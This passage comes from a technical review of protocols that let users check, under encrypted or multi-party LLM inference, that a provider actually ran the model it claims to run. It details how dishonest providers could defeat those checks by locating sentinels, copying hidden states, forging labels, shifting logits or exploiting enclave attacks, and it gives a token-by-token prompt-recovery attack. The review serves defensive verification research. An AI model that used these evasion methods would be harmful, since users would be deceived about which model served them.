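The solution has two drawbacks. Each private system has its own precision and tables, so it would need its own cache for every model. The solution also depends on exact rounding, which not every system has. Pal and colleagues' published code for Protocol 1 uses CrypTen, an SMPC library in which each server rounds its own share. Suppose the servers divide 8 by 4, rounding down. If the shares are 4 and 4, each server gets 1 and the total is 2. If the shares are 3 and 5, they get 0 and 1, and the total is 1. The answer depends on how the user happened to split the number, so an honest result varies from run to run. Gupta and colleagues avoid this shortcut, though their reason is that researchers have found it insecure.

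FHE has a similar limitation, because the CKKS scheme adds a little random noise during encryption and two honest runs don't match exactly. A cache built with the same approximations would remove most of the difference, but somebody would still have to measure the remaining noise and set a tolerance for each system.

### Savings that affect only long texts

A sentinel sequence is a three-token text, even inside a 10,000-token prompt, so a provider might hope to run the model properly on short texts and do less computation on long ones.

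The check does catch some versions of this, such as the common shortcut of letting each token attend only to nearby tokens. The provider can't see which columns belong together, so it must judge "nearby" by the order of the columns, and the user has scattered the sentinels at random. If the provider computes attention only between columns within half the text's length of each other, it saves a quarter of the attention work, but it passes only if all three sentinels fall within such a span, which happens half the time. With a span of a quarter of the text, the chance is about 16%. Rounding every key and value to fewer bits would also change the sentinels' logits.

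The check misses approximations that are accurate for short texts and wrong for long ones. Softmax divides by a sum of exponentials, which Sigma scales so that the largest is 1. The sum is never more than 3 for three tokens, but it can be in the hundreds for a long text. Sigma looks up the division in a table whose size depends on the length of the text. Three tokens need only 256 entries, while a 128-token prompt needs 16,384. If the servers agreed to use the small table, every sentinel's result would be exactly right, but many real tokens would get the wrong attention weights. This would save little work in Sigma but could save more under FHE, where approximating a function over a wide range usually takes more multiplications.

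The sentinels always have position numbers 1, 2 and 3, so the check also never tests whether the provider handles later positions, such as 8,000, correctly.

Longer sentinel sequences would fix both problems. The trusted party could run the model on 1,000 tokens and store the logits at only three positions, which keeps each Llama 3 cache entry at about 1.5 megabytes. The sentinel tokens would lengthen a 10,000-token prompt by 10%, but 1,000 would be far too many for a 100-token prompt.

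### Larger models and mixtures of experts

Pal and colleagues' largest model has 8 billion parameters, while the models people most need to rent have hundreds of billions or more. Fu and colleagues compared Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters and found that size made little difference to honest noise. But they ran each model on a single processor, which they describe as the best case. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* suggests that splitting a model over more processors may add variation, and the largest open-weight models must be split over many.

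Mixture-of-experts models probably have more erratic noise. When two experts are almost tied for a token, a tiny rounding error can change which one runs, which changes the logits by much more than the original error. An honest provider would then pass many checks and fail one by a wide margin. Exact fixed-point arithmetic would prevent this, because the same input would always reach the same experts.

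Karvonen and colleagues tested their auditing method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Differences between A100 and H200 processors made honest results vary so much that the researchers had trouble detecting a small change in sampling temperature. They did not have this trouble when both sides used an H200. They also cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The model always chose the top token, so its replies should have been identical, but it gave 80 different ones.

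Three tokens also use only a few of the experts. Suppose each layer has 128 experts and each token uses eight, chosen roughly at random. A provider that replaced one expert in one layer would pass about 82% of the time, because all three sentinels would miss that expert. Removing enough experts to save much money would be much easier to catch, since the sentinels pass through dozens of layers and would almost certainly need a missing expert in one of them. However, random tokens may use different experts from ordinary text, and a provider could look for experts that matter to real prompts but that tokens in the public cache rarely use.

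## Experiments: marking every real token with hidden noise

The sentinel check tests only a few columns of computation, so a provider that skips or alters some of the others can still pass. Pal and colleagues designed Protocol 2 to detect this, mainly for SMPC, where servers can skip individual tokens. The user hides a secret number in the embedding of every real token. If the model has processed the token, the user should be able to recover the number from the token's final hidden state.

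### Writing the labels and reading them back

Pal and colleagues call the secret "noise", but it works as a label, which the user draws from a fixed set *B*. In their experiment *B* has 100 labels. Each label has its own learned vector, which is as long as a token embedding (2,048 numbers in Llama-3.2-1B). To mark a token, the user joins the two vectors end to end and multiplies the result by a trained matrix *W*, which shortens it to 2,048 numbers again:

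marked embedding = *W* × [token embedding, vector for label *b*]

This layer is the NoiseEmbedder. The user marks every real token and keeps a record of the labels, but leaves the sentinels unmarked so they still match the cache. The mask and encryption are the same as in Protocol 1. The provider runs the ordinary model and returns the final hidden states instead of the logits.

After decryption, the user multiplies each sentinel's hidden state by the model's output matrix and compares the resulting logits with the cache. The user passes each real token's hidden state through a second trained layer, the NoisePredictor, which scores each of the 100 labels. The highest-scoring label must match the recorded one. Suppose the labels for "The cat sat down" are 17, 62, 5 and 88. If the provider skips "sat" and makes up a hidden state for it, the NoisePredictor might return 41 instead of 5, and the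 user would reject the reply. A provider that guesses has a 1% chance of getting the label right.

The user does more work than in Protocol 1, but not much. For a 128-token prompt, the two layers and the output matrix take about 2 billion multiplications, under 2% of what the 1-billion-parameter model needs. Returning hidden states also saves bandwidth, though Pal and colleagues don't mention this. For 131 positions, the hidden states take about 1.1 megabytes before encryption, compared with 67 megabytes for the logits.

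A trusted party has to train both layers separately for each model. A dishonest trainer could produce a NoisePredictor that also accepts a cheaper model's hidden states.

### Training the two layers

The training has two goals: the model should still predict text well, and the label should survive the trip through the model. Pal and colleagues minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over texts and random labels:

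loss = −log P(next token | marked text) + *λ* × (−log P(correct label | hidden state))

The first term is the usual training loss of a language model, and it grows if the marking makes the model's predictions worse. The second is large when the NoisePredictor gives the correct label a low probability. It is about 4.6 for a blind guess among 100 labels and 0.01 when the correct label gets 99% probability. The weight *λ* balances the two terms, and the reported results use *λ* = 3.5.

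The researchers froze all of Llama-3.2-1B's original weights and trained only the two added layers. They used 40,000 samples from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and set aside a fifth for validation. Training took 500 steps, each on 64 sequences of 256 tokens, which amounts to a single pass through the 32,000 training samples. This one-time training therefore takes little compute, at least for a model of this size.

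The NoisePredictor identified the label about 99% of the time. Log-loss on held-out text was about 3.43 with marking and 3.45 for the original model, so marking did no measurable harm on average. In both cases, the model typically gave a probability of about 3% to the actual next token.

However, the comparison is slightly unfair to the original model. The NoiseEmbedder has about 8.6 million trainable parameters, and Pal and colleagues tuned them on the same kind of text they used for the test. This may have improved predictions enough to hide some of the damage the labels caused. Training the same layer with only one label, so that it carries no secret, would give a better baseline.

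Individual answers can also change even if the average does not. Protocol 1 gives the same answer as the plain prompt, apart from rounding. In Protocol 2 the model receives altered embeddings, so its reply may depend on which labels the user drew, which matters to a researcher attributing results to a particular model. Pal and colleagues report no results on downstream tasks, such as answering questions or writing code, and don't report how often the most likely next token changes. They trained the two layers and measured their accuracy only on Llama-3.2-1B, and report no accuracy for texts longer than the 256-token training sequences. Their published code covers only Protocol 1.

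### Honest providers would often fail

An accuracy of 99% per token is too low for a rule that every label must match. Pal and colleagues give the formula for an honest provider's chance of failing, which is one minus the product of the accuracies at all positions, but they don't work it out. If errors are independent, a 128-token prompt gives

1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 72%

An honest provider would therefore fail almost three passes out of four and would have practically no chance of completing a 100-token reply without a failure. The NoisePredictor would need about 99.992% accuracy to bring the failure rate down to 1% per pass.

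The errors may not be independent. If they all fell in the same few passes, only 1% of passes would fail. If they were spread evenly, every pass could contain at least one, because each 128-token pass has 1.28 errors on average. Pal and colleagues could show how many passes fail by reporting the share in which every label matched.

The obvious remedy is to allow a few mismatches. The table shows the effect for 128 real tokens and three sentinels, with independent errors and a separate label for each token. The last column is for a provider that replaces one randomly chosen column with a made-up hidden state:

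| Mismatches allowed | Honest provider fails | Provider that replaces one column passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 37% | 28% |
| 2 | 14% | 62% |
| 3 | 4% | 85% |
| 4 | 1% | 94% |

A rule loose enough for honest providers to pass gives almost no protection against a provider that changes one word, but it still stops one that wants to save money. With four mismatches allowed, a provider that replaces five columns passes only about 1% of the time, and one that replaces 13, a tenth of the total, has practically no chance of passing.

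Using the NoisePredictor's scores would probably work better than counting mismatches. When the predictor gets an honest provider's token wrong, the correct label may well come a close second, while a made-up hidden state would put it anywhere in the ranking. The user could accept a token if the correct label is among the top five. This would raise a guessing provider's chance of passing on one token from 1% to 5%, and might remove most honest failures. Nobody has reported how often the correct label lands in the top five.

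### One label for the whole prompt

The algorithms draw a new label for every token, but Pal and colleagues got their best results, including the 99% accuracy, by using the same label at every position of a text. This appears to affect their security analysis, although they write that it does not. But the attacks described from here on are inferences from the algorithms, and nobody seems to have tried them on a model.

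With a shared label, a provider can skip a column and fill the gap with a copy of another column's encrypted hidden state. The copy decrypts to a state with the right label. The NoisePredictor takes only the hidden state as input, so it cannot detect that the state belongs to a different word. Suppose the provider runs the genuine model on 65 of 131 columns and copies one of the results into the other 66. It passes if all three sentinels are among the 65 and the column it copied was a real token. Ignoring the NoisePredictor's own errors, that happens about 11% of the time, so the shared label is hardly an improvement on Protocol 1.

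Under SMPC, the servers can do this without learning anything. Each server copies its own share from one position to another, and the shares still add up to a valid hidden state. All the servers have to run the same altered program, because if only one did, the result would be random numbers and the check would fail. But skipping columns already requires them all to do that, so Protocol 2 with a shared label fails in the situation it was meant to handle.

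Under FHE, one provider can copy hidden states by itself. The encryption may pack several tokens into one ciphertext, but the provider knows the layout and can move numbers with operations it already needs to run the model. An intact enclave would prevent copying, because outsiders cannot change the program inside it.

Separate labels would stop simple copying, but they are probably harder to recover. Attention lets each position collect evidence for a shared label from all the earlier tokens, whereas different labels on those tokens interfere. The reported accuracy is therefore for the shared-label version of the protocol, while the claimed security requires separate labels.

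A compromise would be to use two labels per prompt and randomly assign one to each token. A copied hidden state would then have the right label half the time, and a provider that filled ten gaps that way would pass about once in 1,000 attempts. This would also need testing.

### Keeping the label without running the model

The encrypted input contains the label, so a provider can carry it through to the output without reading it. Pal and colleagues argue that a provider's chance of returning the right label is at most 1/|*B*| because it cannot know the label, but this bound assumes that the provider makes up a hidden state from nothing. Cheon and Jang's attacks on VERITAS similarly exploited the ability to compute with a secret without knowing it.

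The marked embedding is the sum of a part that depends on the word and a part that depends on the label. A provider could train a small network to ignore the first part and turn the second into a hidden state that the NoisePredictor classifies correctly. Every user needs the same two layers, so the provider could pose as a user to get them and then generate as many training examples as it liked. This network would probably take far less computation than a language model, since it only has to tell 100 labels apart.

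If the provider used the small network on every column, it would fail the sentinel check, because the sentinels' logits have to match the cache. But it could run the genuine model on half the columns and the small network on the rest. It would then have about a 12% chance of passing, as in Protocol 1, even with a separate label for each token. Under FHE, it could have a much higher chance by locating the sentinels through the attention mask and running the genuine model only on those.

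A provider can change a single word even more easily. The NoisePredictor is a single matrix, so its scores depend on only 100 directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions. The provider can raise the logit of a brand name without changing any label score by adding a suitable vector at right angles to all 100. If it does this only in the last column, it passes unless a sentinel is there, so it passes 98% as often as an honest provider. Separate labels make no difference to this attack. Under SMPC with additive shares, one dishonest server could carry it out by adding the vector to its own share.

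The user could make both attacks harder by keeping the two layers secret and regularly training new ones, but then one trusted party could no longer train them once for everybody. An easier first step would be to run the NoisePredictor on hidden states from quantized, fine-tuned and smaller models, a test Pal and colleagues don't report. If it still recovers the labels, they are evidence only that some similar computation took place, and identifying the model depends entirely on the sentinels.

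### SVIP, an earlier check with a trained secret

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2024) describes an earlier method of this general kind. It also trains small networks on a model's hidden states and relies on a secret, but it doesn't use encryption, so the provider can read the prompt. The secret only has to hide the answer the user expects.

To prepare the check, a platform that connects users with providers trains a labelling network, which turns a prompt and a 48-bit secret into a list of 128 numbers. It also trains a feature extractor, which compresses the genuine model's last-layer hidden states into a short vector, and a "head", which predicts the 128 numbers from that vector. A fourth network converts the secret into an embedding. The platform gives the secret to the user and only the embedding to the provider.

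For each request, the provider runs the model on the prompt, feeds the hidden states and the embedded secret into the extractor, and returns the resulting vector of about 4 kilobytes along with the reply. The user computes the 128 numbers once from the vector and once from the prompt and secret, and accepts the reply if the two results are close enough.

Sun and colleagues added the secret because a simpler version failed. In that version, the provider could work out the expected label itself and, without running any language model, search for a vector that produced it. This search succeeded 99.9% of the time.

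The user has to trust the platform, which trains the networks and hands out the secrets. Sun and colleagues call such a third party necessary and compare it to the certificate authorities that vouch for websites. Protocol 2 also needs trusted preparation, but its users draw their own labels, so nobody has to distribute secrets for each request.

SVIP has been tested much more broadly than Protocol 2. Sun and colleagues checked five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters against six substitutes of up to 7 billion. The check wrongly failed an honest provider on 3.0% to 4.4% of prompts and passed a substitute on at most 2.4%. On unfamiliar kinds of prompts, it wrongly failed honest providers up to 16% of the time. The user can reduce both errors by judging a provider on 30 or more prompts together, as long as a dishonest provider cheats on most of them.

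Sun and colleagues also tested attacks in which the provider learns from experience. In one, the provider trains an "adapter" to make a small model's hidden states resemble those of the genuine model. For Llama-2-13B, the adapter's success rate stayed below 50% with up to 400 prompts under the same secret. In another, the provider poses as a user, collects pairs of secrets and embeddings, and learns to recover one from the other. This attack recovered no secrets with 10,000 pairs, 12% to 40% with 200,000, and 60% to 92% with a million. They therefore recommend a new secret every 400 to 600 prompts and new networks after 200,000 secrets. The second limit seems high, since an attacker with that many pairs can already recover up to 40% of secrets.

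The method has had a mixed reception. Sun and colleagues gave an oral presentation of *SVIP* (2025) at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) criticizes SVIP for requiring separate training for each model and a constant supply of fresh secrets. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report that SVIP detects 67% of attacks and their own method 96%. However, their threat model includes adding noise to a model's weights and tampering with its output, while Sun and colleagues designed SVIP to detect the substitution of a smaller model.

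The most serious criticism is that SVIP doesn't verify that the model that passes the check also wrote the reply. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, considers a provider that runs the genuine model only for the check and writes the reply with a cheaper one. An SVIP-style check missed all 11 substitutes that Liu tried, but the set-up made this almost inevitable because the check received only genuine hidden states. Liu also assumes that the user requests the vector after the reply, whereas in SVIP the provider sends the two together.

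The original design still has the weakness, because the vector depends on the prompt and not on the generated words. Sun and colleagues cut or padded their test prompts to 48 tokens. For a prompt of that length and a 500-token reply, a provider could run the genuine model on only the prompt, generate the reply with a small model, and pass the check while doing about 9% of the work of running the genuine model throughout. Protocol 2 avoids this problem by checking every forward pass, including those for newly generated tokens.

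SVIP's record also suggests caution about Protocol 2's security. A provider facing SVIP needs hundreds of examples to imitate the model under one secret, or hundreds of thousands to recover new secrets, and the platform can replace both the secrets and the networks before the provider collects that many. Protocol 2 has no schedule for replacing its two layers, and a provider can generate unlimited training examples for them on its own. Pal and colleagues did not test any provider that trains to defeat the check.

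## What the check requires of the privacy layer

How the user hides the prompt matters a great deal, although Pal and colleagues describe their protocols as largely independent of it. Under FHE, only the user can read the sentinels, but the provider can probably use the encrypted mask to forge a passing reply. SMPC, enclaves and statistical scrambling hide the sentinels less completely, and they fail in different ways.

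### When several servers share the work

Most SMPC systems assume "honest-but-curious" (or semi-honest) servers, which may snoop but never alter the computation. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) surveyed 62 systems based on SMPC, homomorphic encryption or both, and found that 55 make this assumption and only four allow for participants that break the rules.

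A server that breaks the rules can change a number without being able to read it. Suppose the user has split a 7 into shares of 5,012 and −5,005. If the second server adds 3 to its share, the shares add up to 10. The first server can't detect this, because its own share hasn't changed and the messages it receives look random either way. If the second server doubles its share instead, the total becomes −4,998, which has no useful relation to 7.

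One dishonest server can therefore shift any value by an amount it chooses, but it can't run a different model by itself. If it applied different weights to its own shares, the combined result would be noise and the sentinels would expose it. A shift is harder to catch because it can stay within the tolerance, as a small bonus on one word's logit might, or affect a single column that probably holds no sentinel.

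Pal and colleagues distinguish three cases. In the first, at least one server is honest. They write that this server will detect any other server that evaluates its shares on the wrong model, but may have no incentive to report it, so the sentinels are still useful. They don't show how the detection works. An honest server would notice a partner running a model with fewer layers, because the messages they exchange at each layer would no longer match up, but it would not notice a shift.

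It could also miss a substituted model of the same shape. In 49 of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues surveyed, the protocol hides the weights as well as the prompt. A server that supplies the weights could therefore use a fine-tuned or more coarsely rounded copy, and its partner would see only random-looking numbers. The sentinels are useful here because such a copy changes every column.

In the second case, all the servers are dishonest and collude. They pool their shares, read the augmented prompt, find the sentinel sequence in the public cache, return the stored logits and fill in the rest however they like. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their protocols fail in this case. The user can't observe the collusion, since the servers can exchange shares privately. This is a serious risk in decentralized inference, where one person could rent out both servers under two names.

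Some systems rely on an extra party not colluding with the others. Das and colleagues include Sigma, which Pal and colleagues used for their running-time tests, in this group. In other systems, the user's own computer is one of the two parties. This rules out the second case, but the user then has to take part in the whole computation, which is difficult without the hardware to run the model.

In the third case, all the servers are dishonest but at least one doesn't collude. Most SMPC protocols still preserve secrecy here, and Pal and colleagues write that theirs can also detect the cheating. How useful this is depends on what "collude" means. To run a cheaper model, all the servers have to run the same altered program, so they must cooperate on the fraud without pooling their shares. This could happen through carelessness if two companies installed the same software package without knowing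 that it used rounded weights, and the sentinels would catch that. But servers that cheat deliberately could agree on a program that locates the sentinels through the mask.

### Authenticated shares

The standard way to catch a server that shifts values is to attach a tag to every shared number. The servers hold shares of a secret key, Δ, that none of them knows, and shares of a tag, Δ × *x*, for each value *x*. If Δ is 6 and *x* is 7, the tag is 42. A server that shifts *x* to 10 must also raise the tag by 3 × Δ, or 18, which it can't do without knowing Δ. The servers check the tags against the values before they release a result. If Δ is a random 64-bit number, a guess succeeds about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ attempts.

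Cryptographers call a protocol with this kind of protection maliciously secure. With authenticated shares, one honest server is enough to catch any change to the computation, including a change to a single word, which the sentinels usually miss.

The tags at least double the storage each server needs for its shares and the arithmetic it does on them. The servers also have to authenticate the random numbers they prepare for multiplications, which adds further overhead. Das and colleagues call the overhead of malicious security substantial. This overhead is difficult to quantify from published running times, because they found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems is directly comparable. Sentinels add very little work by comparison.

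Sentinels can still reveal that all the servers have switched to the same cheaper model. The tags miss this because they only show that no server departed from the program they are all running. Sentinels are therefore more useful to a user who mainly worries that all the servers have the wrong software, while a user who trusts at least one server to follow the protocol gains much more from authenticated shares.

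### What an enclave's attestation covers

*Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, describes a private chat system that runs on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor and an AMD processor. The AMD chip uses SEV-SNP, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the server's operator can't read it. First, the user's computer and the enclave agree on a fresh encryption key. The user then asks for an attestation report, which both chips sign with keys that their manufacturers built into them. The report includes a hash of the virtual machine's software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. If the hash matches the published one, the user sends the encrypted prompt. The enclave decrypts it and runs the model on the plain text.

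Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlines a similar design in which a separate key server releases decryption keys only to a machine whose boot report is correct. Not all AI chips fully support this kind of protection yet, so Anthropic still relies on its computing suppliers for physical security.

A valid report is evidence that the hardware is genuine and that the expected software was loaded at the start. If that software reads the model's weights from a separate file, the report's hash doesn't cover them unless the software checks the file. The user also needs to know what the hash stands for. Biderman and colleagues ran their demonstration on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where part of the virtual machine's code is closed, so their users had to trust Microsoft as well.

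Pal and colleagues cite no source for their estimate that enclaves slow inference by 5 to 10%, but Biderman and colleagues measured how many queries per second the H100 could handle with and without protection. Averaged over batch sizes, protection reduced throughput by 22% for a 3-billion-parameter model but only 0.3% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Most of the overhead comes from encrypting traffic between the two processors, which matters less when the model has more computation to do. The overhead grows for batches of 32 or more. Attestation also adds 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat.

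The user also has to trust the chip's maker not to sign false reports. Pal and colleagues argue that sentinels reduce the need for this trust, because they check the computation independently. The enclave would then mainly keep the prompt secret.

This argument has a gap, because the secrecy depends on the same signature. The user sends the prompt to whatever program the report attests to, and that program works on plain text. If the maker signed a false report for a dishonest program, the program could read the sentinels and the mask, run the genuine model on three tokens and run one that needs less compute on the rest. Sentinels help only when the program is wrong but not designed to evade them. For example, an operator might load 8-bit weights into otherwise genuine software.

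### Attacks on server enclaves

Researchers broke several server enclaves in 2025 and 2026. *Battering RAM*, reported by The Hacker News (2025), uses a small circuit board placed between the processor and older DDR4 memory. The board redirects protected addresses, which lets an attacker corrupt or replay encrypted data. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended physical attacks to current DDR5 servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

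*TEE.fail* exploits the way these servers encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory traffic can build a dictionary of ciphertexts. Chuang and colleagues used one to extract a key that Intel's attestation depends on from a machine with a fully trusted status, which let them sign any report. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own, and ran an unprotected language-model service that appeared secure.

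Other attacks need no physical access. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, used software to misroute data inside AMD servers, which let them read and write a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* covers four more attacks from 2026, named Mior, Skyfall, StackWarp and DDRop. The table below lists what each attack breaks. The last column is an inference from how the sentinel check works. (The hypervisor is the software that runs a server's virtual machines, and the BIOS is the firmware that starts it up.)

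| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it breaks | Would sentinels help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access | Secrecy and attestation | No |
| Fabricked | Control of the host's software | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | No |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | No |
| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | Secrecy | No, but attestation still shows which software started |
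| StackWarp | Privileged control of the host | Integrity | Only if the attacker's code doesn't read the prompt |
| DDRop | Control of the host's software and brief physical access | Freshness of memory | Yes, against changes made blindly |

Sentinels work best against DDRop, an attack that silently drops writes to memory so that the processor keeps using old data. An attacker who did this but could not read the data might leave part of an old model's weights in place, and the error would show up in every column, including the sentinels'. An attacker who changed only one column would still usually pass the check.

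StackWarp also breaks integrity, the guarantee that nobody can alter what happens inside the enclave. It threatens the sentinels too, because it can let an attacker run code in the enclave, and that code could find them. AMD rated the flaw low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server chips had been available since July 2025.

Manufacturers can fix many software vulnerabilities, but they don't promise to stop physical attacks. AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail because it treats physical attacks as out of scope, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). This policy is reasonable for a guarded data centre but a poor fit for decentralized inference, where the provider may keep the machine at home and has a financial reason to open it. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to verify that a machine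 is in a secure data centre, which helps but requires the user to trust the data centre's operator again.

### Shuffled hidden states

Permutation schemes hide the prompt by shuffling the numbers inside the model. A hidden state of (0.2, −1.3, 0.7) might become (0.7, 0.2, −1.3). Many of the model's functions treat each number separately, so a server can apply them to the shuffled list and someone who knows the order can put the results back in order. This avoids the slowest parts of SMPC. *PermLLM (2024)* shuffles attention scores and reports more than 2¹¹⁷ possible arrangements.

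*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that recovers the prompt one token at a time, without having to try those arrangements. Pal and colleagues' paper has five authors, and four of them, including Pal, worked on this attack. The attack needs the model's weights, which the sentinel check assumes are public.

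The simplest version of the attack starts from unshuffled hidden states. The attacker runs every vocabulary entry through the model as a one-token text and keeps the one whose hidden state is closest to the first observed state. The attacker then tries every entry as the second token after the known first token, and repeats this for each later token. For a 50-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,256, this takes at most 6.4 million trials, instead of the 128,256⁵⁰ needed to try every possible prompt. Using a language model to try likely tokens first reduces the search to about 100 trials per token, and recovering the whole prompt takes about two minutes.

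Shuffling the numbers within each state barely slows the attack, because the attacker can sort the numbers in the observed state and in the candidate's state before comparing them. If the scheme also shuffles the order of the tokens, the attacker compares each candidate with every remaining state. The attacker can still start with the first token, because only its state depends on no other token. Thomas and colleagues tested 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens at six depths in each of two models. With both kinds of shuffling, they recovered 99.0% to 99.9% of prompts perfectly from Gemma 2 and 97.6% to 98.9% from Llama 3.1.

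Thomas and colleagues conclude that PermLLM and two similar schemes, STIP and Centaur, are insecure. STIP and Centaur relied on a theorem that a shuffled vector is, on average, less statistically correlated with the original than a single number computed from the original. Thomas and colleagues reply that even a single number can be enough to tell candidate tokens apart. The conference version, *Hidden No More* (2025), reports that adding noise doesn't reliably help either.

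PermLLM has a partial defence, as it says the shuffled values go to the user, who already knows the prompt, and not to the provider. The attack therefore matters when a user hands that role to another company. If the user keeps the role, the sentinels stay hidden from the provider at those steps, but the user has to take part in each one.

Other researchers have confirmed that hidden states reveal text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible (2025)* proves that different prompts almost always lead to different hidden states, and presents a similar token-by-token attack. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy (2025)* reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States (2026)* recommends treating a model's last hidden states and the text itself as equally sensitive.

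Sentinels are even easier to recover than ordinary prompts because they come from a public list. The provider can run all 50,000 cached sequences through the first few layers in advance and store the 150,000 resulting states, which take about 2.5 gigabytes per layer for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When a request arrives, the provider sorts and compares the states, finds the three that match, and runs the genuine model only on those. Nobody seems to have tried this on the sentinel check, but it takes less searching than the attack that Thomas and colleagues carried out.

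*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* mixes the hidden states with a secret matrix instead of shuffling them, so each row the provider sees is a weighted sum of many tokens' states. The paper tests the mixing by training a 60-million-parameter model to undo it. A known sentinel may be easier to find than an unknown prompt, because the provider could test whether a stored sentinel state is a weighted sum of the rows it sees. With 103 rows of 4,096 numbers each, an unrelated state would almost never pass that test. This attack is an inference from the basic design, and added noise could make the test less reliable.

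### Tokens spread over many machines

After breaking the permutation schemes, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues proposed a replacement, *Cascade*, which divides the tokens among several machines. If one machine holds tokens 1, 2, 7 and 8, for example, its operator would have to guess tokens 3 to 7 together to continue the token-by-token attack. With Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000, that could take about 10²⁷ trials.

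Cascade is much faster than cryptographic methods. A pass through the small model BERT-Base took 0.74 seconds when spread over 18 machines, compared with 0.09 seconds without protection. Thomas and colleagues don't claim provable security, but they found that known attacks, including models trained to fill in missing words, recovered little of the text at suitable settings.

Cascade doesn't hide the sentinels, even if it protects the prompt. Each machine receives its own tokens in plain text, and a random word such as "glacier" stands out among ordinary ones. The machines that compute attention also receive pieces of the mask, whose zeros separate the sentinels from the real tokens. The gaps between a machine's tokens don't hide the sentinels either, because a sentinel's hidden state depends only on the other sentinels in its sequence, and the full sequence is in the public cache.

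A machine could therefore process its sentinels correctly and use coarsely rounded weights for all its other tokens. Every machine could do this without colluding, and the check would still pass. Pal and colleagues mention Cascade as a privacy method but don't analyse their protocols under it.

The table compares the privacy layers. In every case, the user also has to trust whoever built the logit cache.

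| Privacy layer | Whom the user must trust | What the sentinel check adds | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHE | Nobody, as long as the encryption holds | Catches a provider that simply runs a cheaper model | Using the encrypted mask to locate the sentinels |
| SMPC with honest-but-curious servers | At least one server, and any helper, not to collude | Catches substituted weights and shared faulty software | Collusion, small shifts by one server, or a joint program that uses the mask |
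| SMPC with authenticated shares | At least one server to follow the protocol | Catches a wrong model that all the servers run together | Collusion, or a joint program that uses the mask |
| Enclave | The chip's maker and anyone with physical access | Catches wrong weights in genuine software and some blind changes to memory | Any dishonest program or attack that can read the prompt and alter the computation |
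| Permutation | Any party that receives the shuffled states | Very little | Matching hidden states against the public cache |
| Token-sharding | Each machine to do its own work honestly | Very little | Machines that recognise the sentinels they hold |

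## Running times, and the rival methods of 2026

Of the privacy layers in the table above, Pal and colleagues benchmarked only SMPC. They ran Protocol 2 on Sigma, the two-server system, and compared it with zkLLM, the zero-knowledge proof system from 2024. Both handled Llama-2-7B on an A100 graphics processor with a 128-token prompt, to which Protocol 2 added three sentinels. All times are in seconds:

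| Tokens generated | Protocol 2, local network | Protocol 2, wide-area network | zkLLM | Checking Protocol 2 | Checking zkLLM's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 369.7 | 0.17 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 227.7 | 236.6 | 3,889.3 | 1.87 | 11.80 |
| 50 | 1,189.0 | 1,194.0 | 19,550.8 | 3.73 | 59.24 |
| 100 | 2,260.0 | 2,301.0 | 35,860.1 | 18.27 | 117.30 |

Protocol 2 is 15 to 17 times faster in these measurements. A 100-token reply takes it 38 minutes, while zkLLM needs ten hours. Checking is fast in both cases. (The 3.73 seconds for 50 tokens looks like a slip, since every other row works out at about 0.18 seconds per token.)

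The wide-area times are implausibly short. Pal and colleagues assume a delay of 60 milliseconds on that network, and Sigma's servers have to exchange messages for every softmax, activation function and normalization. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with at least four such steps each, so the delays alone should add more than seven seconds per pass. The table shows 0.1 seconds, about the time needed to send the user's request once. The wide-area column therefore probably covers the user's link to the servers but not the link between them. Servers run by two independent companies may well be far apart, which would make the real time longer.

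The user sends 73 kilobytes for the first pass and about 14 megabytes in total for 100 passes, as the text grows from 131 to 230 tokens. Each server also returns its share of the hidden states, which is about 2.1 megabytes for the first pass at four bytes per number.

### What the privacy costs and what the check costs

Hiding the prompt takes nearly all of the 22.1 seconds. The sentinels increase the number of tokens by 2.3%, which adds about half a second if the time grows in proportion. Without protection, an A100 would need roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds for the same pass, so Sigma makes inference more than 1,000 times slower.

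A user who already runs Sigma to keep prompts private can therefore add the check with little extra running time. For a user who only wants to know which model ran, and doesn't mind the provider reading the prompt, the 22.1 seconds is hard to justify unless every kind of proof takes even longer.

The sentinel check under FHE is slower than a proof, even by the figures that Pal and colleagues quote. The FHE system THOR takes about 10 minutes to run the 110-million-parameter model BERT-Base on 128 tokens. zkLLM takes 74 seconds to prove a pass of OPT-125M, a model of similar size, over 2,048 tokens.

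### One proof can cover a whole reply

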